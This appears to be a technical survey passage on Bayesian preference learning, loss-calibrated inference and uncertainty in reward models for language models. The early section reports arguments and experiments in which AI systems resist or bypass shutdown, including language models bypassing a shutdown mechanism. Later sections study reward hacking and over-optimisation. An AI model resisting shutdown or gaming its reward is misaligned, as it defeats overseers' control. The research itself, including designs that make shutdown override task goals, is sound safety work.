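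Uncertainty about the person's utility doesn't guarantee that a robot will defer, and a robot can be made to defer in other ways. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the person is the robot's only source of information in their game. With another source, the robot might gain by disabling its off switch, learning what it needs elsewhere, and deciding for itself. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and colleagues that even a robot with the same goals as the person may resist shutdown if it has private information. The person may then switch it off for reasons the robot can see are mistaken.

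*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises work by Milli and colleagues showing that when people are imperfectly rational, a machine that infers their preferences and acts on them can do better than one that follows instructions literally. In the worked example, this happens when V = 0.5, where obeying a rejection lowers expected utility. The advantage depends on a good model of the person, but a machine with a bad model would conclude just as confidently that disobeying is better.

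Some designers therefore prefer that shutdown not depend on expected utility. Benavoli and colleagues propose a *lexicographic* utility, which ranks actions first by whether they comply with a shutdown instruction and uses task utility only to break ties. No gain on the task can outweigh an instruction to stop, however certain the machine is. They cite experiments in which language models released in 2025, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes bypassed a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

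*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also uses lexicographic utilities and obtains its guarantees without uncertainty about preferences. It also proves that a machine can respond to human intervention without producing a net benefit, and vice versa. A posterior over utilities is still useful in a machine with this design, because the shutdown rule doesn't determine which task decisions to refer to the person.

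### Fitting the approximation to the decision

With the exact posterior, inference and decision are separate steps. The machine computes the posterior once and can then find the best action for any loss. Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani (2011), in *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian*, argue that this separation fails for approximations. Every approximation discards some information, and the loss determines which information the decision can do without. They propose judging an approximation q to the posterior p by

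R_p(action chosen under q) − R_p(action chosen under p),

where R_p is the expected loss under the exact posterior. This is the regret from acting on q.

The paper illustrates the idea with a nuclear power plant whose temperature is unknown. The posterior has a large peak at safe temperatures and a small one near the point of meltdown. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance understates the probability of overheating, so an operator who relies on it keeps the plant running when shutting it down would be better. Another Gaussian fits the posterior less closely but leads to the right decision.

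Minimising the regret directly would require the exact posterior, so the paper uses an indirect method, *loss-calibrated inference*. It subtracts the loss from a large constant to get a positive utility, then alternates between two steps. The first fits a Gaussian to the product of the posterior and the current action's utility, which gives more weight to cases where that action does well. The second picks the best action under the new Gaussian.

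They tested it on Gaussian process classification with a probit likelihood, using a Laplace approximation in the fitting step. Each of the 100 simulated datasets had 15 observations, and the test points came from the same range as the training data. The loss for a false negative was always 1, while the loss for a false positive varied. The scores below run from 0 for the best possible decisions to 1 for always making the opposite decisions.

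| Cost of a false positive | Laplace | Loss-calibrated Laplace | EP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.0005 |
| 0.38 | 0.0025 | 0.0022 | 0.0020 |
| 0.19 | 0.0099 | 0.0084 | 0.0011 |
| 0.05 | 0.1891 | 0.1890 | 0.0033 |

When both errors have the same loss, the best decision is to predict the more probable class, and all three methods were almost perfect. When a false positive has a loss of only 0.05, the best decision is to predict the positive class whenever its probability exceeds about 5%, so the probabilities must be accurate near that threshold. The Laplace approximation did badly here, probably because it pulls confident predictions towards one half, and calibrating it to the loss hardly helped. EP did far better without using the loss, so in this test a more accurate general approximation worked better than a specialised one.

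EP can also fail at such a threshold. In the running example with s² = 100, the exact probability that the person chooses B after choosing A once is 4.5%. EP gives 9.9% and Laplace 27.5%. If a shop should stock B only when this probability exceeds 5%, both approximations would lead it to stock B when it shouldn't.

Morais and Pillow's *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (2022) combines loss calibration with EP, as Lacoste-Julien and colleagues had suggested. The method treats the expected utility as another factor alongside the likelihood factors and gives it its own Gaussian term. In a version of the reactor problem, ordinary EP, variational inference and loss-calibrated variational inference all led to leaving the reactor on, while loss-calibrated EP led to shutting it down. Morais and Pillow report only modest improvements on Gaussian process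 classification. So the large benefits come from examples whose posteriors have two separate peaks, which the posterior for a probit model with fixed hyperparameters can't have.

*Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities* (2019) extends loss calibration to decisions with a continuous range of outcomes, such as how much of a product to order. All these methods require a new fit for each new loss, so a machine that recommends options, warns about bad ones and defers to the person would need a separate approximation for each task.

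*Correcting Predictions for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2019) instead leaves the approximate posterior unchanged and trains the decision rule that uses it. The method works with any approximation, does not require refitting the posterior when the loss changes, and clearly outperformed loss-calibrated inference in some of the experiments. A developer could train a deferral rule in the same way, using past cases in which the person's considered judgement later showed whether the machine should have asked.

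## Choosing the next comparison to show a person

A program that learns a person's preferences can usually show only a limited number of comparisons, so it has to choose them carefully. Each answer takes the person's time and provides at most one bit of information. The usual solution is to score each possible comparison with an acquisition function, which is computed from the posterior, and show the person the comparison with the highest score.

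A useful score for a comparison must take into account the spread of the posterior as well as its centre. Suppose the estimated utility difference is zero for two pairs of options. The person has compared the first pair 100 times and picked each option 50 times, but has never compared the second pair. The posterior for the second pair's utility difference is much wider, so an answer about that pair could change it a lot, while one more answer about the first pair would change almost nothing.

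### Information gain

The information-gain rule of Houlsby and colleagues, which also goes by the name BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), gives a comparison with utility difference d the score

I = h( E[Φ(d)] ) − E[ h(Φ(d)) ], with h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The function h measures in bits how uncertain a yes-or-no outcome is. The first term is the total uncertainty about the person's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if d were known exactly, because the person chooses noisily. The difference is how much information the answer is expected to give about the utilities.

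In the running example with s² = 1, the first term is 1 bit before any data and the second is 0.721 bits, so the first question should yield 0.279 bits. Asking again should yield 0.197 bits after one choice of A and 0.150 bits after two.

With a point estimate, the two terms are equal, so every comparison scores zero. A program could instead use the first term alone and ask about the pair whose estimated utilities are closest. The highest score would then go to comparing an option with itself, because the two utilities are identical.

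Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, prove that information gain gives this trivial question the lowest possible score. They also derive a formula that needs no sampling when the posterior is Gaussian. If d has posterior mean m and variance V, in units of the person's noise, then

I ≈ h( Φ( m/√(1 + V) ) ) − √( c/(c + V) ) exp( −m²/(2(c + V)) ), with c = (π ln 2)/2 ≈ 1.09.

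For the first question in the running example, this approximation is within 0.001 of the exact value. The formula in their paper uses only half the noise variance in its second term, which makes the gain too large. The version above uses the same variance in both terms.

### Searching for the best option

Information gain treats all utilities as equally worth knowing. Someone looking for the best hotel doesn't need to know which of two bad hotels is worse. Preferential Bayesian optimisation therefore uses scores that favour options that might be the best. The program often pairs a new candidate with a reference option, the best found so far, and d is then the candidate's utility minus the reference's.

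The *upper credible bound* is the upper end of a credible interval for d, so a candidate scores well if it could plausibly be much better than the reference. *Expected improvement* is E[max(d, 0)]. When the status quo is worth 0, this is also the value of deferring to a person who never errs. *Thompson sampling* draws one utility function at random from the posterior and proposes the best option under it, so it proposes each option with the posterior probability that the option is best.

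The table applies these rules to two candidates. The first is probably slightly better than the reference. The second is probably slightly worse, but its utility is much more uncertain. The Thompson sampling results assume that the program has only these two candidates and that their utility differences are independent.

| Rule | Score for a Gaussian posterior | m = 0.2, V = 0.04 | m = −0.1, V = 1 | Score with a point estimate |
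|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | formula above | 0.018 | 0.278 | 0 |
| Upper credible bound (95% interval) | m + 1.96√V | 0.59 | 1.86 | m |
| Expected improvement | m Φ(m/√V) + √V φ(m/√V) | 0.22 | 0.35 | m if positive, otherwise 0 |
| Thompson sampling | one draw from N(m, V) | proposed 62% of the time | proposed 38% of the time | m |

The first three rules choose the uncertain candidate, and Thompson sampling often does too. A program with a point estimate would always choose the other candidate. If the program estimates that the reference is the best option, expected improvement is zero for every candidate, and the other two search rules propose the reference again.

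In *qEUBO*, Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023) score a pair of options by the expected utility of the better one, E[max(u(x), u(y))]. They prove that showing the highest-scoring pair is optimal when the program has one question left and the person answers without error. In that case, the pair also maximizes the *knowledge gradient*, the expected rise in the highest posterior mean after one answer.

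The two scores differ if the person makes errors. In the running example with s² = 1 and no data, the better option is expected to be worth 0.399 more than the average of the two. An error-free answer would identify the better option and gain the full 0.399, while a noisy answer gains only 0.282, half the posterior mean difference of 0.564. The knowledge gradient accounts for the noise but is harder to compute. Before *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* gave an exact formula, programs for preferential optimisation had to approximate the knowledge gradient.

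### Asking the same question again

An acquisition function can lead to bad questions if the approximate posterior is inaccurate. Suppose s² = 100 and the person has chosen A over B once. The program can ask about A and B again, or about a new pair of similar options whose utility difference has prior variance 1 and is unrelated to d. The new question should yield 0.279 bits under every method, because there are no data on that pair yet and so nothing to approximate.

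| Information gain from asking about A and B again | Exact | EP | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one choice of A | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.63 |

With the exact posterior, the program would choose the new pair, but with either approximation it would repeat the previous comparison. The Laplace approximation greatly overestimates the chance that the person picks B next, so it also overestimates how much the program would learn by asking again. More answers barely correct this. After ten choices of A in a row, the exact gain from asking again is 0.02 bits, but the Laplace estimate is still 0.45 bits, so the program would keep repeating the question.

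Benavoli and colleagues observed this kind of repetition in active learning, where a program chooses which items an expert should label. They used eight standard classification datasets with 178 to 6,435 items, and the task was to separate the first class from the rest. Each run started with 10 labelled items, and the program then chose 90 more by information gain. They did 10 runs per dataset with each of Laplace, EP and the SkewGP.

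The SkewGP was the most accurate on all eight datasets and clearly better than EP on six. With the Laplace approximation, accuracy often did not improve as labels were added. Laplace also had the lowest share of distinct items among its final labels on every dataset, and the SkewGP had the highest.

The labels in these datasets never change, so asking for the same one again wastes a query. Forbidding repeats might have closed much of the gap. A ban on repeats would be less effective with people, since the program could still ask about a pair almost identical to an old one. The ban could also prevent useful repeats, because a person's second answer may differ from the first.

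Some of the differences in accuracy may come from the kernel hyperparameters rather than the inference methods. Each method had its own hyperparameters, and those for the SkewGP were chosen using the block-based lower bound instead of an approximate marginal likelihood.

### Optimisation with comparisons

Benavoli and colleagues also used the three methods to search for the maximum of six test functions with one to six inputs. Each run began with 5 random comparisons and had a limit of 100. They repeated each experiment 20 times, with the same starting comparisons for every method. The program always compared a new candidate with the best option so far and kept the winner for the next comparison.

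The SkewGP found better options than Laplace and EP on all six functions, whether the acquisition function was the upper credible bound or a combination of information gain with the logarithm of the candidate's probability of winning. In the paper's formula for this combination, the information gain has a minus sign in front of it. Maximising that formula would favour uninformative comparisons, so the sign is probably a misprint.

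This procedure is likely to produce skewed posteriors because the reference has won every comparison since it became the reference. In a second version of the experiment, the program measured the function directly at every fourth step. The SkewGP still did best, but its lead was smaller, because a measurement with normally distributed noise adds no skew.

The acquisition function also affects how much the approximation matters. In an earlier one-dimensional test with fixed hyperparameters, Benavoli and colleagues found a smaller gap between the SkewGP and Laplace under Thompson sampling than under the other rules. Thompson sampling's random draws make it try different options, which probably makes it less sensitive to errors in the posterior's spread. The later experiments computed the scores for all three methods from 3,000 posterior draws, even where Laplace and EP had exact formulas, so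 that randomness in the draws would not favour one method.

The SkewGP's developers ran all these experiments, so independent evidence is valuable. *Towards Practical Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Skew Gaussian Processes* (Takeno et al., 2023) confirms that Gaussian approximations can give inaccurate probabilities for the outcome of a comparison, but also finds that MCMC can be too slow in practice, even with the paper's more efficient version.

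Their alternative, the *hallucination believer*, draws one set of noisy utility differences that agrees with all the person's choices and treats it as real data. Given these differences, the posterior is exactly Gaussian, so the program can choose the next option with standard formulas such as expected improvement. Each question uses a new random draw, which adds exploration much as Thompson sampling does. Combining the method with acquisition functions designed for preferences made the program explore too much.

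### Good results with the Laplace approximation

Two recent papers use the Laplace approximation and compare against the hallucination believer. *DT-PBO* (2025) replaces the Gaussian process with a decision tree. The tree divides the options into groups by their features, such as how oily a piece of sushi is, and gives every option in a group the same utility. The method estimates the uncertainty about the groups' utilities with a Laplace approximation and selects the pairs with qEUBO.

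The experiments used eight test functions with two to six inputs, starting from 20 comparisons and adding 200 more. The tree beat both the hallucination believer and a Laplace Gaussian process with qEUBO on three functions, most of them with many sharp peaks and valleys. It was competitive on three more and clearly worse than the hallucination believer on the other two, which were smoother. The tree was 10 to 400 times faster than the Gaussian process methods. For sharply varying utilities, the assumptions about the function's shape therefore mattered more than treating skew accurately.

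*DT-PBO* also used real rankings of ten kinds of sushi to simulate people's answers. A knockout tournament would need nine comparisons to find a person's favourite. The tree and the Laplace Gaussian process each needed fewer in about 70% of cases.

Menn and colleagues studied problems with up to 102 adjustable settings, where searching the whole space becomes inefficient, so their methods search near the current best option. One, TuRPBO, uses Thompson sampling or qEUBO within a region that expands after several successes in a row and shrinks after several failures. Another, PrefSQP, compares the current option with random points nearby and uses the slope and curvature of the estimated utility function to decide where to move.

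PrefSQP uses the posterior's spread very little. It moves in a direction set by the MAP estimate alone, and the random points provide the exploration. It then uses Thompson sampling to set how far it moves, but always taking the full step worked about as well. Menn and colleagues left uncertainty out of the choice of direction because they did not trust the Laplace covariance enough. They also prove that the approximation affects the error in the estimated slope and curvature only through the gap between the posterior's mode and its mean.

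PrefSQP consistently did better than GIPBO, a related method that follows only the slope and can use the Laplace covariance to choose informative comparisons. This shows that a method can search well with what is nearly a point estimate if it has another source of exploration. It does not prove that random comparisons are as good as informative ones, because PrefSQP also uses curvature. In general, the local methods did best on problems with many settings and steep peaks, while methods that searched the whole space remained competitive on smoother or smaller problems.

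Menn and colleagues also report computing times. Dividing a run's computing time by its number of comparisons gives roughly how long a person would wait between questions.

| Test function | Comparisons | Laplace with qEUBO | Hallucination believer | PrefSQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartmann, 6 settings | 60 | 0.6 s | 2.9 s | 0.4 s |
| Rosenbrock, 16 settings | 160 | 1.1 s | 4.5 s | 0.4 s |
| Levy, 32 settings | 320 | 2.2 s | 24 s | 1.7 s |

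People may accept a three-second wait between questions, but few would answer 320 questions with 24 seconds between them. Neither paper isolates the effect of the inference method, because the hallucination believer used expected improvement while the Laplace Gaussian process used qEUBO.

### Questions put to people

Bıyık and colleagues tested their information-gain formula with ten people and a robot that played a form of mini-golf. Each person privately gave eight targets scores from 2 to 9. The robot didn't know the scores or where the targets were, and could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. The person watched pairs of shots and said which shot in each pair was better.

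Each learning method received 15 comparisons from each person. The researchers then tested the method's predictions on five random comparisons and asked the person to rate the shot the method ranked highest.

| Method | Correct predictions | Rating of final shot (1–9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen comparisons | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random comparisons | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear utility, chosen comparisons | 62% | 3.4 |

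Choosing the comparisons helped, even with a Laplace approximation. The linear model did badly because its best shot is always at an extreme of speed or angle, while many people preferred targets in the middle. All the differences from the first row were statistically significant, but their size is uncertain with only ten people and 50 test comparisons. The study had no version with EP or exact sampling, so it can't show whether a better posterior would have led to better comparisons.

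The benefit of choosing questions also depends on where the predictions need to be accurate. In simulations with a car and a throwing robot, Bıyık and colleagues tested predictions on a deliberately varied set of movements. They warn that random questions can look as good as chosen ones, or better, when the test movements are also random, because most random movements are uninteresting.

Using other people's answers can also reduce the number of questions, which is useful for tasks such as tuning a hearing aid, where listening tests take time and tire the listener. In *Multi-Task Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Birlutiu, Groot and Heskes used sound-quality comparisons from 14 people with normal hearing and 18 with impaired hearing, 576 from each person. For each person, they learned a prior from the others in the same group and compared its predictions with those from a flat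 prior.

When the two sets of predictions disagreed, those based on the learned prior were right more often, and the advantage was largest after only a few comparisons. Choosing the listening tests actively was left for future work. A learned prior would also change which tests are worth choosing, since questions that nearly everyone answers the same way would yield little information.

In *CUPID in the Model Zoo*, Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake (2026) present a method for helping people choose a language model. It treats each model as an option with an unknown utility, uses a Laplace approximation for the posterior, and asks the person to compare answers from the two models with the highest upper credible bounds. The method also learns which of several hidden objectives matter to the person, accepts comments such as "I need a cheap model", and penalises expensive models. An optional penalty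 on models chosen often in recent rounds limits the kind of repetition seen in the active-learning experiments.

In 20 simulated runs with 25 models, CUPID always found a model that suited the user, even without the comments or the cost penalty. In a blinded study with 51 participants, it did better overall on both quality and cost than a Bradley–Terry method based on the ranking site LMArena. Its advantage in quality was larger when people's objectives were harder to state. The Bradley–Terry method used neither cost nor comments, so the study provides little evidence about the Laplace approximation itself.

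With only 15 comparisons, drawing 3,000 samples from the exact posterior takes a small fraction of a second, so people would not have to wait for it. Scoring every possible question takes longer, because 1,000 options form about 500,000 pairs, and averaging over 3,000 samples for each pair requires 1.5 billion evaluations of the likelihood. The Gaussian formula needs only one evaluation per pair. A program can combine the two by selecting a few hundred promising pairs with the formula, then using the exact samples to score only those pairs, although it would miss any good question that the Gaussian approximation ranked too low.

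## Uncertainty in reward models for language models

Exact sampling takes little time with 15 comparisons, but reward models can have billions of weights, and developers fit them to tens or hundreds of thousands of comparisons. Most developers therefore use a point estimate. Researchers who want a measure of uncertainty usually treat only a small part of the network as unknown.

### Training on comparisons

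A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. Its main layers, the *backbone*, turn a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers h, the *embedding*. A final layer, the *head*, turns the embedding into a score, r = wᵀh. The training data are pairwise comparisons of answers to the same prompt. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of

−log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ), with σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

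This is maximum likelihood for the Bradley–Terry model, so it produces one network that gives one score per answer. If training also pulls the weights towards zero, the result resembles a MAP estimate.

Developers use the scores in two main ways. In *best-of-N sampling*, as *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) describes it, the language model generates N answers independently and the program returns the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

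### Why the best score is too high

Suppose the true quality of an answer is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and its score is the quality plus an independent normal error, also with mean 0 and variance 1. An answer that scores s has an expected quality of s/2. The highest-scoring of 100 answers has an average score of 3.55 but an average quality of 1.77. The error is zero on average across all answers, but picking the highest score favours answers with large positive errors.

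Adding candidates still helps in this case, because every answer has the same error variance. Adding candidates can do harm if the reward model is much less accurate on some answers than on others. Suppose one answer in 100 is unlike anything in the training data, and its error has standard deviation 5 instead of 1. An unusual answer that scores s then has an expected quality of only s/26.

| Candidates | Average score of the winner | Average quality of the winner | Chance that the winner is unusual | Average quality if chosen by posterior mean |
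|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.06 | 3% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 1.45 | 22% | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 7.9 | 0.66 | 84% | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 12.8 | 0.49 | nearly 100% | 2.72 |

As the number of candidates grows, the winner's score keeps rising, but its quality peaks and then falls. This is called *over-optimisation* or reward hacking. With 1,000 candidates there are about ten unusual answers, and the reward model usually overrates at least one of them enough that it outscores all the ordinary ones.

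The last column uses the posterior mean of the quality, which is s/2 for ordinary answers and s/26 for unusual ones. Choosing by this number avoids the problem, consistent with the earlier result that the best choice from a fixed list is the option with the highest posterior mean. Calculating it requires knowing how large the errors are for each kind of answer, which a single score doesn't show.

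### Over-optimisation in experiments

Asking people to judge every answer would take too long, so most experiments use a larger "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labels the training comparisons for a smaller *proxy* model and later judges the answers the proxy chooses. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) trained proxies on 1,000 to 4,000 comparisons. The proxies' rank correlations with the gold model were only 0.19 to 0.36, and the quality of the best-of-N answer rose with N up to a point and then fell.

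Reinforcement learning can push optimization much further. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example. When asked about companies that give back to the community, a language model that had undergone long training repeated phrases such as "ensure quality and quality". The proxy reward model scored this answer 7.1, while the gold reward model scored it −0.9.

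The problem persists in more recent work. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a language model with 1 billion weights to summarise Reddit posts. With an ordinary reward model, the gold model rated its summaries above human-written ones 56% of the time at the best point in training, but only 21% at the end. As training went on, the proxy's accuracy on the language model's new summaries fell towards 50%, the accuracy of random guessing.

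### What each method treats as uncertain

No method in common use puts a full posterior on all the weights. The methods differ in which part they treat as unknown.

| Method | Treated as uncertain | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace on the last layer | Weights of the head | Backbone |
| Laplace over low-rank adapters | Small trained changes to the backbone | Original backbone weights |
| Ensemble of heads | Head, represented by several point estimates | Backbone |
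| Ensemble of adapters | Adapter and head, represented by several point estimates | Original backbone weights |
| Variational head | Features of each answer and the weights on them | Backbone, itself a point estimate |
| In-context Beta model | Probability that one answer beats another | All network weights |

*Last-layer Laplace* treats the embeddings as known features, which reduces the problem to a linear utility with a logit likelihood. Write uᵢ for the chosen answer's embedding minus the rejected one's in comparison i, and mᵢ for the fitted score difference. If each head weight has prior precision λ, the Laplace approximation is a Gaussian centred on the fitted weights, with precision matrix

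H = λI + Σᵢ σ(mᵢ)(1 − σ(mᵢ)) uᵢuᵢᵀ.

The variance of the score difference between two answers with embeddings h and h′ is then (h − h′)ᵀH⁻¹(h − h′). It is large when the answers differ in a direction that the training comparisons did not cover. But if the backbone gives a good answer and a nonsensical one nearly the same embedding, the variance is close to zero, no matter how wrong the scores are.

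*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) lets more of the network vary. It keeps each large weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains a change BA, where B and A are thin matrices with far fewer entries. Yang and colleagues train the reward model this way, then apply the Laplace approximation to the adapter weights, which are the entries of B and A. They treat the score as approximately linear in these weights near their fitted values, so each score has a normal distribution centred on its value at the fitted weights. Its variance is gᵀΣg, where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the adapter weights and Σ is their covariance. This variance can reflect uncertainty about how the backbone represents an answer. However, the posterior may have several peaks, and the approximation describes only the area around one.

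An *ensemble* consists of several reward models trained from different random starting points, sometimes on different samples of the data. The developer uses the average of their scores in place of a single score, and the standard deviation of the scores as a measure of uncertainty. An ensemble needs no curvature matrix, but its members are not draws from the posterior, and the spread of their scores depends partly on how the developer initialised them. Ono and colleagues also cite evidence that ensembles can't prevent reward hacking when all the members make the same mistake.

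The training loss depends only on score differences, so all of one ensemble member's scores can shift by a constant without changing its fit. This shift makes the members appear to disagree. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares several methods for measuring uncertainty, avoids this by penalising scores far from zero.

### A comparison of four designs

*RewardUQ* tests a last-layer Laplace approximation, an ensemble of 20 small neural-network heads, an ensemble of 8 LoRA adapters, and *Monte Carlo dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of the final embedding 20 times to see how much the score changes. The reward models have 0.6 to 32 billion weights, but the adapters and dropout are tested only on models with up to 4 billion. The training sets contain about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and the test set is RewardBench, a standard collection of answer pairs.

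Each method gives an interval for each answer's score, and a prediction counts as confident if the two intervals don't overlap. If a is the share of correct predictions, CT the share that are confident and correct, and CF the share that are confident and wrong, the main measure is

CT / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − CF / ((1 − a) + 0.2a).

For example, a model scores 0.58 if it is right 80% of the time, and 60% of its predictions are confident and right while 5% are confident and wrong. A point estimate with the same accuracy scores 0.40, because its intervals have zero width and so all its predictions count as confident.

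Last-layer Laplace did best in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads on the smallest training set. The starting network mattered more than the method. Laplace and the ensemble of heads did much better when they started from a reward model trained on about 26 million comparisons than from a general language model. Both methods rely on fixed embeddings, so they benefit most from good ones. The methods had similar calibration, meaning their probabilities matched the observed frequencies about equally well.

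The Laplace version used here leaves out the factor σ(mᵢ)(1 − σ(mᵢ)), because recomputing it after every new comparison would take too long in active learning. The factor is at most ¼, so without it each comparison counts for at least four times its proper precision, and for 57 times when the fitted difference is 4. All four methods also compute the bounds on a preference probability from separate intervals for the two answers, which ignores the correlation between their scores. For example, two answers with identical embeddings must have equal scores in the Laplace model, so the preference probability is exactly ½, but the bounds may still be far apart.

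These choices may affect the ranking of the methods. *RewardUQ* also did not test whether better intervals lead to better language models after reinforcement learning.

### Subtracting a penalty

Apart from deferral, developers use the uncertainty mainly to penalise doubtful scores and to decide which comparisons to collect. Yang and colleagues tried two penalties, one proportional to the score's standard deviation and the other to its variance. With 1,000 candidates in the earlier example, subtracting one standard deviation of the error lowers the chance that an unusual answer wins from 84% to 37%, and subtracting two lowers it to 7%.

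An exact posterior mean already allows for the errors, so maximising expected utility does not by itself justify such a penalty. The penalty is useful when the score is not the posterior mean or when the model is wrong, which is likely for answers unlike the training data. An analyst may also use it because they value caution for its own sake. But the analyst has to choose k, and setting it too high means rejecting good answers only because they are unfamiliar.

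In their 2024 experiment, Yang and colleagues generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and used a small proxy with 70 million weights. Under the MAP score, quality fell when N was large, and both penalties reduced the fall. Averaging an ensemble's scores also did much better than the single MAP score, and adding Laplace penalties improved the results further. The combined penalty uses the variance within each member but ignores disagreement between the members' scores, so it may miss part of the uncertainty.

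Ono and colleagues apply a related idea to reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the language model generates a group of answers, and the *advantage* of an answer is its score minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so an error in the sign pushes the language model the wrong way. Their method, SignCert-PO, calculates how far the head weights would have to move to reverse the sign:

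Δ = |advantage| / (distance of the answer's embedding from the group's average embedding).

It then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the degree of caution. With ε = 0.4, an answer with advantage 2 and distance 4 has Δ = 0.5, so its advantage shrinks to 0.4. An answer with advantage 0.5 and distance 0.5 has Δ = 1, so its advantage shrinks to 0.3. The first answer's advantage was four times the second's but is now only a third larger, because its embedding is more unusual. If Δ is below ε, the method reverses the direction of the update.

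They also work out what a last-layer Laplace posterior would imply. The advantage is linear in the head weights, so it is normally distributed around the value given by the point estimate. If that value is A and the standard deviation is s, the probability that the sign is wrong is Φ(−|A|/s). Averaging the advantage over this posterior leaves the update unchanged, so the Laplace covariance can affect training only through a penalty or a weight. A posterior from EP or exact sampling could also change the update through its mean.

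|advantage|/s is the same as Δ, except that it measures distance using H. Because Δ does not use H, SignCert-PO treats the comparisons as if they constrained the head equally in every direction. This loses information, but the method doesn't need the reward model's training data, which developers often lack when they use someone else's model.

The experiments compared SignCert-PO with an ordinary reward model, an ensemble with a penalty for disagreement, and AdvPO, which uses the embeddings of the training data to build a pessimistic score. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the gold model preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer.

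| Task and language model | Before training | Point estimate | Ensemble penalty | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
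| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

The point estimate did as well as SignCert-PO with Qwen2.5 1.5B on summaries and beat the ensemble penalty on all four summary tasks. An ensemble of three full-sized reward models did no better with Pythia 1B, so the small size of the ensemble members doesn't explain this result. On the instruction tasks, however, training with the point estimate made both language models worse.

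Simpler remedies also recovered much of the loss. With Pythia 1B, the point estimate would have reached 55.8% if training had stopped at the best moment, close to SignCert-PO's 60.0%, though a developer without a gold model may not know when to stop. Retraining the reward model on new answers during reinforcement learning brought the point estimate to 57.6%. SignCert-PO's advantage was largest with 116,000 comparisons, one per prompt, and shrank as the number of comparisons grew. The settings for every method were chosen using the gold model, so these results are better than a developer could expect without one.

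### Variational reward models

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the head with a sum of products of non-negative numbers. Each answer has a list of factors θ for qualities such as conciseness, and its score is θᵀΦ, where Φ is a shared list of weights. Gamma priors push most entries close to zero. Variational inference fits a Weibull distribution to each entry, and the backbone computes the distributions for θ from the text. The aim is to stop the model from relying on misleading features such as length.

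The table gives percentage accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same source as the training data. GRM is a point-estimate model with an extra training term that regularises the embeddings.

| Base model | Training comparisons | Bradley–Terry | Ensemble | GRM | Bayesian non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | 68.8 | 69.9 | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | 72.1 | 72.8 | 73.2 | 77.0 |
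| Gemma 2 2B | 40,000 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 77.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 400,000 | 76.6 | 76.9 | 78.9 | 78.8 |

The Bayesian model was clearly better than the plain Bradley–Terry model, but GRM did as well as the Bayesian model with the stronger base model and more data. On a set of deliberately misleading pairs, the Bayesian model also reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.49 to 0.12.

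It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from uncertainty. The model also makes its features sparse and non-negative, which could help a point estimate too. Duan and colleagues weight the divergence from the prior by 10⁻⁵ in the training objective, while the standard variational bound weights it by 1. The fitted distributions are therefore poor approximations of the posterior that the stated priors imply.

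They also used the scores for reinforcement learning and tested two language models on eight benchmarks. They report average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points over the models before training, but averaging their individual benchmark scores gives gains of only 7.5 and 0.2. Two benchmarks, on reading comprehension and trivia, account for nearly all of the first model's gain. In a blind test with 50 pairs of answers, two experts preferred the first model's answers after training 51% of the time and its answers before training 31%. The results show that training helped, but not that it helped more than training with an ordinary reward model would have.

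*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* instead puts a distribution on the probability that one answer beats another. A user can change the standard of judgement without retraining by changing the example comparisons in the prompt. The network gives each answer a utility and a confidence. The difference in utilities sets the mean μ of a Beta distribution, and the two confidences set its concentration τ. A higher τ makes the distribution narrower.

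The Bayesian model's accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. A fixed Bradley–Terry model reached 70.2% without any examples, so the point estimate did about as well on ordinary preferences. The Bayesian model's main benefit is that it can follow unusual standards, including reversed ones.

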